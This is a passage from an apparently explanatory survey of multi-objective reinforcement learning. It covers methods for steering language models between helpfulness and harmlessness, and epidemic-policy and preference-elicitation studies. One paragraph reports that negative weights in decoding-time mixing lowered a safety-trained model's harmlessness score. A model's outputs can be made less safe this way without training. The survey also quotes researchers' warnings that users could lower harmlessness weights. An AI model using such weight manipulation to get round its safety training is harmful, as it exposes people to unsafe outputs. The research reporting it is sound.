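| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Averaging did slightly worse on the news task and about equally well on the other two, but used two training runs instead of many. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024; not the envelope Q-learning team) later found that direct training consistently beat averaging when they trained an assistant.

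### Where averaging falls short

Rame and colleagues also report failures of averaging, which works best when the rewards are similar. In image captioning, direct training did better than averaging when one of the rewards was the METEOR score. The model trained only on METEOR got worse on the other scores. Direct training also did better in image generation when they combined two aesthetic rewards with a detector for unsafe images. The detector tended to give poor images better scores.

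In another captioning test, they trained a model on an equal mix of two rewards and included it in the averages. This improved the front, so the averages of the two specialists alone had not been Pareto-optimal. They suggest that a developer with a larger budget could train a few intermediate models and average between neighbours.

A model with only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, shows what can go wrong. Suppose its rewards are

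$$R_1 = 1 - 0.9x^2 - 0.1y^2, \qquad R_2 = 1 - 0.1(1-x)^2 - 0.9(1-y)^2$$

The first specialist ends up at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1). Each scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. Averaging their parameters equally gives (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.75 on both. But the first reward depends mostly on $x$ and the second mostly on $y$, so training directly on the equally weighted rewards would reach (0.1, 0.9), which scores 0.91 on both. Averaging can't reach that point because it mixes every parameter in the same proportion.

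Rame and colleagues prove a bound on this loss for rewards of this quadratic form. The bound depends on how much more sensitive one reward is than the other to the same parameter. Here the largest ratio between the two sensitivities is 9, and the bound at equal weights is 0.16, which equals the loss in the example. With a ratio of 2 the bound would be 0.03, and if both rewards were equally sensitive to every parameter, averaging would lose nothing.

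### The exact answer is a geometric mean

Reward models make mistakes, and a language model that trains too hard against one may learn to exploit them. Fine-tuning therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. For a given prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

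where $y$ is a complete answer, $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. The solution has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, much like the entropy bonus in the maze.

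Now let the reward be a weighted sum, $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$, and let $\pi_i$ be the optimal specialist for $r_i$ with the same starting model and penalty. Because the weights sum to one, the starting probability can be split into powers:

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta} \;=\; \prod_i \Big(\pi_0(y)\, e^{r_i(y)/\beta}\Big)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}$$

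The best model for any weights is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the specialists, rescaled so its probabilities sum to one. Two perfectly trained specialists would be enough to construct the best model for every linear preference between their rewards.

Suppose there are two equally likely answers, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), a penalty coefficient of 1 and weights of (0.7, 0.3):

| Answer | Starting model | First specialist | Second specialist | Geometric mean | After rescaling |
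|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.542 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.363 | 0.40 |

Direct training gives the same result. The weighted rewards of the answers are 0.7 and 0.3, so the first answer gets a probability of $e^{0.7}/(e^{0.7}+e^{0.3})$, or 0.60.

Picking a specialist at random, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, would give the first answer a probability of 0.59, which is almost the same. The difference is much larger when a good compromise exists. If we add a third answer with rewards (0.6, 0.6), make all three equally likely at the start, and lower the penalty coefficient to 0.1, each specialist gives this compromise only 1.8% of the time, and so does a random choice between them. The geometric mean with equal weights gives it 58% of the time, because each specialist almost never gives the other's most likely answer.

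Taking a geometric mean of probabilities amounts to averaging their logarithms. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that averaging parameters has the same effect if the specialists differ only in a final linear layer. In earlier layers, parameters multiply each other, so averaging them can have a different effect. If a network's output is the product of two parameters, then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Shi and colleagues describe the same problem in the attention layers of language models, where reversing the signs of two matrices leaves a specialist's behaviour unchanged but ruins the model made by averaging its parameters with another specialist's.

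Specialists that start from the same parameters are unlikely to end up that far apart. Rame and colleagues show that when specialists are close together, the difference between averaging their parameters and averaging their outputs shrinks with the square of the distance between the specialists. But Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases no weighted average of the parameters gives the optimal model.

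### Mixing while the model writes

Shi and colleagues' alternative, multi-objective decoding, applies the geometric mean directly. Each specialist computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. For each token, the algorithm averages the logarithms of these probabilities using the user's weights. It adds the token with the highest average to the answer and repeats. The user can change the weights without new training.

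Token-by-token mixing is still an approximation, because the exact result applies to whole answers. Suppose both specialists begin with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%. After "No" they continue in the same way. After "Yes" there are two possible continuations, and each specialist chooses a different one 99% of the time. With equal weights, the geometric mean over whole answers gives "No" a probability of 77%, since the specialists agree on it. Token-by-token mixing still starts with "Yes" 60% of the time, because the probabilities for the first token don't reflect the later disagreement.

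In experiments with Llama 2 7B, multi-objective decoding generally produced better Pareto fronts than parameter averaging. When helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging. It balanced harmlessness and humour less well than direct training did.

It can also combine models of different sizes, provided they use the same tokens. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general answer quality. With three quarters of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. The mathematics score rose from 33 to 44, and the toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.6. The main drawback is that every model in the mixture has to run for every token.

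The weights can be negative, which creates a safety problem. Weights of −4 on harmlessness and 5 on helpfulness lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9. Anyone who can mix a safety-trained model's probabilities this way can make its outputs less safe without training a harmful model.

*MATO* (2026) mixes predictions without fine-tuning any specialists and adjusts the mixture as it generates the answer. It traded off helpfulness and humour substantially better than other methods that need no training. Writing the reward weights into an ordinary model's prompt gave good answers, but they were poorly spread along the Pareto front.

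### Learning several objectives from comparisons

The formula for the optimal model implies that if a model is optimal for some reward, the difference in reward between two answers is $\beta$ times the difference in $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$. Direct preference optimisation uses this to train a language model on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

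*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) extends the method to several objectives. Suppose the developer already has a reward $r_1$, perhaps derived from an existing specialist, and comparisons of answers for a second objective. If $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ is optimal for the weighted sum, then for any two answers $y$ and $y'$,

$$r_2(y) - r_2(y') = \frac{1}{w_2}\left[\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y')}{\pi_0(y')} - w_1\big(r_1(y) - r_1(y')\big)\right]$$

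In the two-answer example, the difference between the logarithms is 0.4 and the first reward contributes 0.7, so the right side is (0.4 − 0.7)/0.3 = −1. This matches the second reward, on which the first answer scores 0 and the other scores 1. Training adjusts the model until these differences fit people's comparisons.

In theory, this gives the same model as direct training with reinforcement learning, but more efficiently. However, each choice of weights still needs its own training run. Shi and colleagues found that their decoding method did slightly worse than this approach on a safety task but was much more convenient. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* covers at most three objectives and doesn't test long conversations or mathematical reasoning.

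### Models that take the weights as input

A single language model can also take the preference as an input, as preference-conditioned networks for robots do. Yang and colleagues' Rewards-in-Context writes target scores into the prompt:

1. Score every answer in an existing dataset with all the reward models, and add the scores to its prompt.
2. Fine-tune the model to reproduce each answer from the prompt and its scores.
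3. Ask the model for answers with very high target scores, keep those that score well on at least one reward, and train on them too.
4. When a user supplies weights, convert them into target scores.

With two rewards and weights of (0.7, 0.3), the target for the first reward is its highest score in the data, and the target for the second is 60% of the way from its lowest score to its highest. The method labels each answer with the scores it achieved, much as robot runs are relabelled, but needs only supervised learning. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it achieved better trade-offs than both direct training and parameter averaging.

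Other methods change the model's parameters instead of its prompt. *Conditional Language Policy*, by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, presents a general framework for training one model to cover different trade-offs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes their parameter-based version as feeding the reward weights into the attention layers. Panacea instead uses the reward weights as scaling factors inside adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model.

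All of these methods require choosing which weights to train on. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that a prompted model trained mostly on balanced weights learned good trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but its front for humour and helpfulness collapsed. Sampling more extreme weights restored the humour and helpfulness front.

The MAESTRO method adjusts which weights it samples during training. Each prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the algorithm gradually shifts towards weights for which the model's answers have low utility. This differs slightly from optimistic linear support, which looks for the largest possible gain. In the maze, balanced weights have the lowest utility even for an agent that already knows every useful route, so an algorithm that favours low utility could keep training on those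 weights when there is nothing left to learn.

In the experiments, MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives for which Lee and colleagues report it, and it was also the cheapest method. The table compares its training time with the earlier measurements by Yang and colleagues:

| Method | GPU hours, Yang and colleagues | GPU hours, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 1,477 (5 weightings) | 102 (11 weightings) |
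| Rewarded soups | 623 | 18.5 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 153 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | – | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | – | 9.0 |

Rewards-in-Context took a quarter as long as rewarded soups in the first study but slightly longer in the second, so its speed advantage seems to depend heavily on the set-up. MAESTRO took about as long as one run of direct training.

Lee and colleagues also scored the answers with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO still scored highest, while the scores of Rewards-in-Context fell sharply, which suggests that it had overfitted to particular reward models. In another test, they trained MAESTRO on one pair of objectives, then steered it between another pair by changing only the prompt. Its answers covered four to five times the range of the untrained model's. But the untrained model was Llama 2 7B, from 2023, so the test is weak evidence about how well newer models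 follow such prompts.

### Training the mixtures together

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, return to mixing parameters. Their method, LambdaMix, has one adapter per reward but trains the adapters together. At each step, it draws weights, mixes the adapters in those proportions, generates several answers and scores them on every reward. It then combines the scores using the same weights and updates the adapters. LambdaMix therefore trains the mixtures that users will get, whereas rewarded soups relies on separately trained specialists mixing well.

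They tested this on Qwen3.5-9B with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest average score as the weights change:

| Version | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Only the mixture varies in training | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Only the reward weights vary in training | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
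| Neither varies in training | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Users get substantial control only if the mixture and the reward weights vary together. Hypervolume alone is a poor measure of steerability, because the version in which neither varies gives users almost no control but has a higher hypervolume than the prompted model.

One test prompt asked about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined and offered ethical strategies instead. With equal weights, it explained how claims of scarcity create urgency and warned against fake countdown timers. With all the weight on helpfulness, it explained how an inflated original price makes a discount look better. The harmlessness scores of these answers were 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8, so the weights don't change every answer in the expected direction, though they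 mostly do on average.

The method also worked on mathematics problems with extra instructions about format, length or wording. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the weight on correctness increased accuracy from 47% to 95%, while compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%. None of the eleven settings dominated another.

LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than every averaging and conditioned method on these two tasks, across all four language models. On Olmo 3 7B, however, it scored lower on both tasks than a method that selects among separately trained adapters and their average. LambdaMix needed 32,000 training answers, compared with 160,000 for five directly trained models. All the tasks had only two objectives.

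Karouzos and Aletras didn't include MAESTRO in their comparison, so it is unclear whether better training weights would have given their prompted model a wider range. An algorithm could also choose difficult weights for a mixture of adapters.

### Who gets to set the weights

These experiments all use research versions of openly available models, and none of the main studies reports results from a deployed assistant. It would be hard to tell from the outside whether a commercial assistant used such a method, because a slider for caution or brevity might change the mixture of specialists or might just add an instruction to the prompt.

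A provider would also have to decide which weights to allow. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could lower the weight on harmlessness, and recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful target scores. Rame and colleagues support personalisation but want limits on it, partly because a model that adapts to each user could reinforce that user's biases.

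Even with safe limits, few people would know whether they want to give helpfulness a weight of 60% or 70%. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that users seldom state explicit weights and instead expect a model to adapt as they interact with it.

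## Epidemic control in Belgium: how a person picks from the set

Someone who can't say whether an objective deserves a weight of 60% or 70% may still recognise an acceptable outcome. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) trains a network that takes the desired outcome, rather than weights, as input. The paper studies Belgium's exit from its first COVID-19 lockdown in May 2020, when tighter restrictions meant fewer hospital patients but also fewer social contacts.

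The study uses an epidemic model that Abrams and colleagues had fitted to Belgian hospital admissions and antibody surveys. For each of ten age groups, the model tracks how many people are susceptible, exposed, infectious, in hospital, in intensive care, recovered or dead. The spread of the virus depends on a contact matrix, a table of how often members of each age group meet members of the others. Each week, the policy chooses what share of normal contacts, from 0 to 1, people keep in each of three settings: work and transport, school, and leisure and everything else outside the home. Contacts at home stay the same.

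The lockdown corresponds to (0.2, 0, 0.1). The simulation starts on 1 March 2020, the lockdown begins on 14 March, and the agent takes control on 4 May. The simulation ends on 31 August, when the school holidays end, and schools stay closed in July and August whatever the agent chooses. One objective is to limit either infections or hospital admissions. The other is to limit the social burden, approximated by the contacts people lose through the restrictions.

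The epidemic model informed Belgian policy makers during the pandemic, but the study doesn't report that any authority used the learned policies. The study appeared almost two years after the exit it simulates, so it couldn't have guided that decision.

### Asking for an outcome

The method extends *Pareto Conditioned Networks*. A single network takes the current state, a desired return and the number of steps left, and outputs an action. It learns from labelled examples, which come from the agent's own past runs. Suppose a three-week run has rewards of (−300, −50), (−200, −40) and (−100, −10), where the first number counts admissions and the second lost contacts in some unit. The run provides three examples:

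| Weeks left | Return from this week on | Action to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (−600, −100) | The first week's |
| 2 | (−300, −50) | The second week's |
| 1 | (−100, −10) | The third week's |

Even a bad run is a correct example of how to get the result it got, much as the robot arm's failed attempts are correct examples of how to reach the spots where it ended up. In the original version, the network chooses from a list of actions, and training makes the recorded action more likely. Restrictions can take any value between 0 and 1, so Reymond and colleagues instead have the network output three numbers and train it to minimise their squared distance from the recorded ones.

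To follow a request, the agent subtracts each reward from the desired return, much as in Pareto Q-learning, and counts down the remaining steps.

The first runs are random, and imitating them would only reproduce poor results. The algorithm therefore picks a past run that no other dominates and gives the network a slightly higher target, raising the return in one objective by at most one standard deviation. If the network improves on the past run, the new run becomes training data for the next round. The algorithm stores a limited number of runs, giving priority to those that are close to the front and far from their neighbours.

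On a grid task with two to nine objectives, Pareto conditioned networks did better than an evolutionary method when there were five or more objectives, but the evolutionary method had a similar or smaller worst-case error when there were four or fewer.

### Requests that nobody can meet

Any set of weights is a valid request, because some policy is always best for it, but a desired return may be impossible to achieve. If a minister asks for no admissions and no lost contacts, the network still outputs an action, even though no training example had that return. It cannot signal that the request can't be met.

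The countdown then moves the target even further from anything in the agent's training data. After a first week with rewards of (−300, −50), the remaining target is (0, 0) − (−300, −50) = (300, 50), which would require a negative number of admissions and lost contacts. The resulting policy could easily be worse in both objectives than one the user could have had by asking for less. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* predicts reliable behaviour only for returns within the range of the training data or marginally above it. Neither study tests requests far outside that range, so it is unknown how much worse the policy would be. The obvious precaution is to let users choose only from returns that the agent has already achieved.

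Stored returns can mislead if the environment is random, because each comes from a single run that may have been lucky. When Reymond and colleagues trained on a random version of the epidemic model, the stored results for infections looked better than those from the deterministic version, but the policies fell further short of their stored results when run repeatedly.

For hospital admissions, the average result of each policy fell short of the request by a mean of 0.7% of the range in the deterministic model (1,059 extra admissions) and 2.4% in the random one (3,633 extra admissions). The paper prints these two counts in the opposite order, which doesn't fit its percentages. The network is fairly accurate, but a health minister would still want to know about a mean shortfall of 3,633 admissions.

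### What the learned policies did

Reymond and colleagues compared the learned sets with 100 fixed policies, each of which keeps the same level of restrictions throughout. The last column shows how far a set is, on average, from the best outcomes found in any run, with each objective rescaled:

| Trained to limit | Epidemic model | Hypervolume | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Deterministic | 0.679 | 0.010 |
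| Admissions | Random | 0.674 | 0.017 |
| Infections | Deterministic | 0.668 | 0.021 |
| Infections | Random | 0.659 | 0.028 |
| Fixed policies | – | 0.600 | 0.058 |

For the same social burden, some learned policies led to over 20,000 fewer admissions than the fixed ones. The compromise policies flattened the epidemic's peak and relaxed restrictions gradually over the summer. Even the strictest policy began to lift restrictions at the end of July, when the epidemic had mostly faded. Under policies aimed only at reducing admissions, each person lost more than a thousand social contacts over four months.

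The fixed policies are a weak baseline because they can't react to the epidemic. A simple rule that tightens restrictions when case counts pass a threshold would have been a harder test for the learned Belgian policies. In *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020), such rules performed nearly as well as some of the learned policies, although the learned set still offered more options with a clear trade-off.

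The study also found that some policies trained to limit hospital admissions scored well even though they lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over. Infections grew exponentially in late August, but the simulation stopped before most of the resulting patients reached hospital. Other policies had similar admissions and social burden without this late surge, so a user who saw only those two totals couldn't tell the two kinds of policy apart.

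### Asking people to compare

The Belgian set contains more than 100 policies, and the study leaves the choice among them to the decision maker. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, developed a method to help with this step. They ask users to compare outcomes, since people find this easier than giving scores and answer more consistently over time. The method assumes that each user has a utility function $u$ but perceives it with some random error of size $\sigma$. The probability that the user prefers outcome $\mathbf{v}_1$ to $\mathbf{v}_2$ is then

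$$P(\mathbf{v}_1 \succ \mathbf{v}_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{u(\mathbf{v}_1) - u(\mathbf{v}_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities differ by 0.1 and $\sigma$ is also 0.1, the user picks the better outcome 76% of the time.

The method uses the person's answers to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the utility of every outcome and how uncertain each estimate is. It then shows the outcome with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far, which favours outcomes whose estimated utility is high or uncertain. It also uses the fact that more of every objective is better. For the first few questions, it assumes all objectives matter equally, and it adds imaginary comparisons with the best and worst conceivable outcomes.

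Zintgraf and colleagues compared several ways of asking users which outcomes they prefer. In pairwise comparison, the user chooses between the previous winner and one new outcome. In ranking, the user inserts each new outcome into a complete list. In clustering, the user picks a favourite and sorts the rest into good and bad. With simulated users and five objectives, ranking generally found the best outcomes and pairwise comparison did worst, especially when the answers contained a lot of error.

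Fifty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk then chose among job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. In one minute, they answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 of the other kinds, and reached similar utility with each kind. Most participants preferred ranking, and clustering was the least popular. But they followed a written description of someone else's preferences, so the study doesn't test how well the method finds what people want for themselves.

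A test with the city of Amsterdam came closer to a real decision. Zintgraf and colleagues simulated 256 settings of the traffic controls in one of the city's busiest areas and scored them on 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths for different directions and road users. After they removed the dominated settings, 75 remained. Two municipal experts searched these with both kinds of question until they were satisfied:

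| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First method used | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise comparison | 22 questions, 4 min 6 s | 20 questions, 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking | 8 questions, 1 min 43 s | 12 questions, 6 min 14 s |

Both experts found the tool useful and preferred ranking. They chose the same setting with ranking but different settings with pairwise comparison, so at least one expert's traffic plan depended on the method used. Two people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result is a reason to show users their final choice next to some alternatives.

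### Making the set smaller

Another way to help is to show fewer policies. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) groups the learned policies into clusters, so a user can compare a few types first. This suits the Belgian set because policies 60 to 140, in order of strictness, all begin by continuing the lockdown and differ only in when and how fast they relax it. A minister could first decide whether to continue the lockdown at all, then look at the timing. The clustering would have to take behaviour into account, though, or it would group policies with a late surge in infections with the safe ones. *TREX* (2026) explains learned trade-offs by clustering pieces of behaviour rather than whole policies.

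*Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Decision Support in Multi-Objective Optimization* describes a method in which a person answers a few questions and then sees a short menu of good solutions. The method worked well on test problems with up to nine objectives.

Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, involves the user during training. It argues that a complete set is expensive to compute and can overwhelm the person who has to choose. Zeng modified Xu and colleagues' prediction-guided algorithm for robots so that the user picks a favourite from the current front after every round. If the favourite scores $z$ in some objective, the algorithm continues only with policies that score at least

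$$\ell(z) = z - \delta\sqrt{|z|}$$

in that objective, where $\delta$ sets how much slack to allow. The table shows how many million training steps each method needed to reach a target, with five runs per entry. Runs stopped after 5 million steps on the first task and 7.5 million on the second.

| Task | Target | With user's choices | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | Balanced | 2.4 | 2.0 |
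| Car on a hill | Mostly speed | 2.9 | Failed in all runs |
| Car on a hill | Mostly fuel | 1.6 | 3.1, failed in 2 runs |
| Half-cheetah | Balanced | 3.8, failed in 2 runs | 1.7 |
| Half-cheetah | Mostly speed | 6.2, failed in 4 runs | 2.7, failed in 1 run |
| Half-cheetah | Mostly energy | 3.1 | 6.5, failed in 4 runs |

Guidance helped with most of the one-sided targets and hurt with the balanced ones. On the half-cheetah, the search often got stuck because the limits excluded policies that could have led to something better. The "users" were fixed formulas that kept picking the same policy. A person might have noticed the lack of progress and tried another, but might also have got tired, which wasn't tested in the thesis. Narrowing the search also loses part of the benefit of learning a set, since a second user with different preferences would need a new run.

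### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, infer a user's weights from the user's actions, without asking questions. They first train an agent that can act on many different weights and record the total rewards it earns with each. They then train a second network to predict the weights from the rewards. To prepare this network for imperfect demonstrators, they add unnecessary steps to three quarters of the examples.

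On a convex version of Deep Sea Treasure, the network identified a correct range of weights for all ten treasures, even when the demonstrator wasted a step or two. Two earlier methods got eight or nine right. The demonstrators were trained agents, not people, and they made the kind of mistakes the network had trained on. The network was less accurate in a task that involved collecting coloured items alongside another agent. For a cooperative demonstrator that gave red items a weight of 0.30, it inferred 0.07.

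Inference from behaviour assumes that people act almost optimally for their own preferences, which is doubtful for a government in March 2020. If ministers imposed a strict lockdown because they didn't know how dangerous the virus was, the network would infer that they cared little about social contact.

### What the engineers still decide

The argument for learning a set of policies is that users, not engineers, should choose the trade-off. In the Belgian case, engineers still made many choices before any user could see a policy.

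They chose objectives that leave out deaths, lost income and lost education, although the epidemic model includes deaths. A missed school day or a missed evening in a bar counts only by the number of contacts lost. The published formula for social burden counts lost contacts between two susceptible people or two recovered people, but not between a susceptible person and a recovered one. If a fifth of the population had recovered, the rest were susceptible, and people mixed evenly, the formula would count only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the lost contacts. A policy that let more people catch the virus would therefore appear to impose a smaller burden. No choice of weights can correct this afterwards. The choice of objectives also mattered in the schizophrenia trial, where adding quality of life as an objective brought back two drugs that the analysis had ruled out.

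Engineers also chose which policies were possible. The agent can close schools or workplaces for everyone, but it can't set different rules for different ages or regions. It can plan only to the end of August, so the late surge in infections looked harmless. Someone also has to decide what to display, because the surge would be visible in a weekly chart of infections but isn't in two totals.

Reymond and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call lost contacts a proxy, suggest adding a fuller economic evaluation, and want public health experts to interpret the results in a broader context that includes education and well-being. These are reasonable answers, but adding an objective or extending the horizon requires retraining. Users can postpone only the trade-off between the objectives that the engineers included.

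There may also be no single user. Older people face most of the risk of severe illness, while children lose schooling. The Belgian objectives add up the effects on everyone. If each group had its own objective, people could use the set to see who gains and who loses under each policy, but they would still have to decide whose interests should prevail.

Kim and colleagues, in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, make this disagreement easier to handle by choosing a small portfolio of policies. They measure the welfare of $n$ groups with a generalised mean:

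$$M_p(\mathbf{v}) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls, the worst-off group counts for more, until only that group matters. Suppose one policy gives two groups (9, 1) and another gives them (4, 4). The first has higher welfare when $p$ is above 0.5, and the second when $p$ is below 0.5. A portfolio with both policies is enough for every view of fairness in this family. If the groups can accept 80% of the best possible welfare, (4, 4) alone is enough, because it falls furthest short at $p = 1$, where its welfare is 4 and the best is 5. Kim and colleagues provide algorithms that guarantee such a percentage for larger problems. A portfolio leaves people fewer policies to debate, but they must still agree on one.

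### Learning the objectives from people

Engineers could also give up some control over the rewards. In *LEMUR*, several people, called teachers, watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and say which they prefer. The algorithm trains a separate reward model for each teacher, then trains six policies that weight the teachers differently. Each teacher's satisfaction is an objective, and the set of policies shows possible compromises between the teachers.

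Most of the experiments use scripted teachers, such as one that prefers a robot to run fast and another that prefers it to save energy. An agent trained with a single reward model, learned from all the teachers' pooled answers, made no progress. A stronger baseline, which also pools the answers but learns several policies, had a clearly lower hypervolume than LEMUR on the hopper and about the same on the other three tasks. LEMUR still did reasonably well when 15% of the answers were wrong. In a small test with people, the researchers acted as the two teachers and gave 200 answers each in under half an hour. The policies trained on their answers produced visibly different ways of running, but the teachers knew the method, so the test is weak evidence of how ordinary users would manage.

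LEMUR also still needs engineers. Its main version receives a profile of each teacher, which lists how important components such as speed and energy use are to that teacher. A version without profiles also learned good compromises. In both versions, someone has to choose the teachers and the final weights between them.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object that asking about one objective at a time reduces the task to several single-objective problems. They show a person two complete runs and allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Standard methods discard a pair if the person can't decide, but here the answer "incomparable" is useful because it shows where the objectives conflict.

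Their model predicts the answer from $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the difference between the two runs in each objective. It gives every answer a score and makes its probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. With two objectives, the scores are

$$\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2}, \qquad -\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2}, \qquad \alpha, \qquad \gamma\,\frac{|\delta_1 - \delta_2|}{\sqrt{2}} + \beta$$

in the order listed above. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, the model gives these probabilities:

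| Difference between the runs | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (4, −4) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 98% |

Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. That answer has to be likely at (4, −4) and at (−4, 4), but not at (0, 0), halfway between them. Its training error is therefore low at both ends and high in the middle, so the error is not convex, because a convex function is never higher in the middle than at both ends. Drago and colleagues prove that this happens for every model with sensible limits when there are at least two objectives, so training may settle on a poor solution.

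They also assume that the number of objectives is known. Finding the smallest number of objectives that can account for a set of comparisons is NP-hard, so in practice an engineer has to decide which criteria matter and explain them to the people who make the comparisons.
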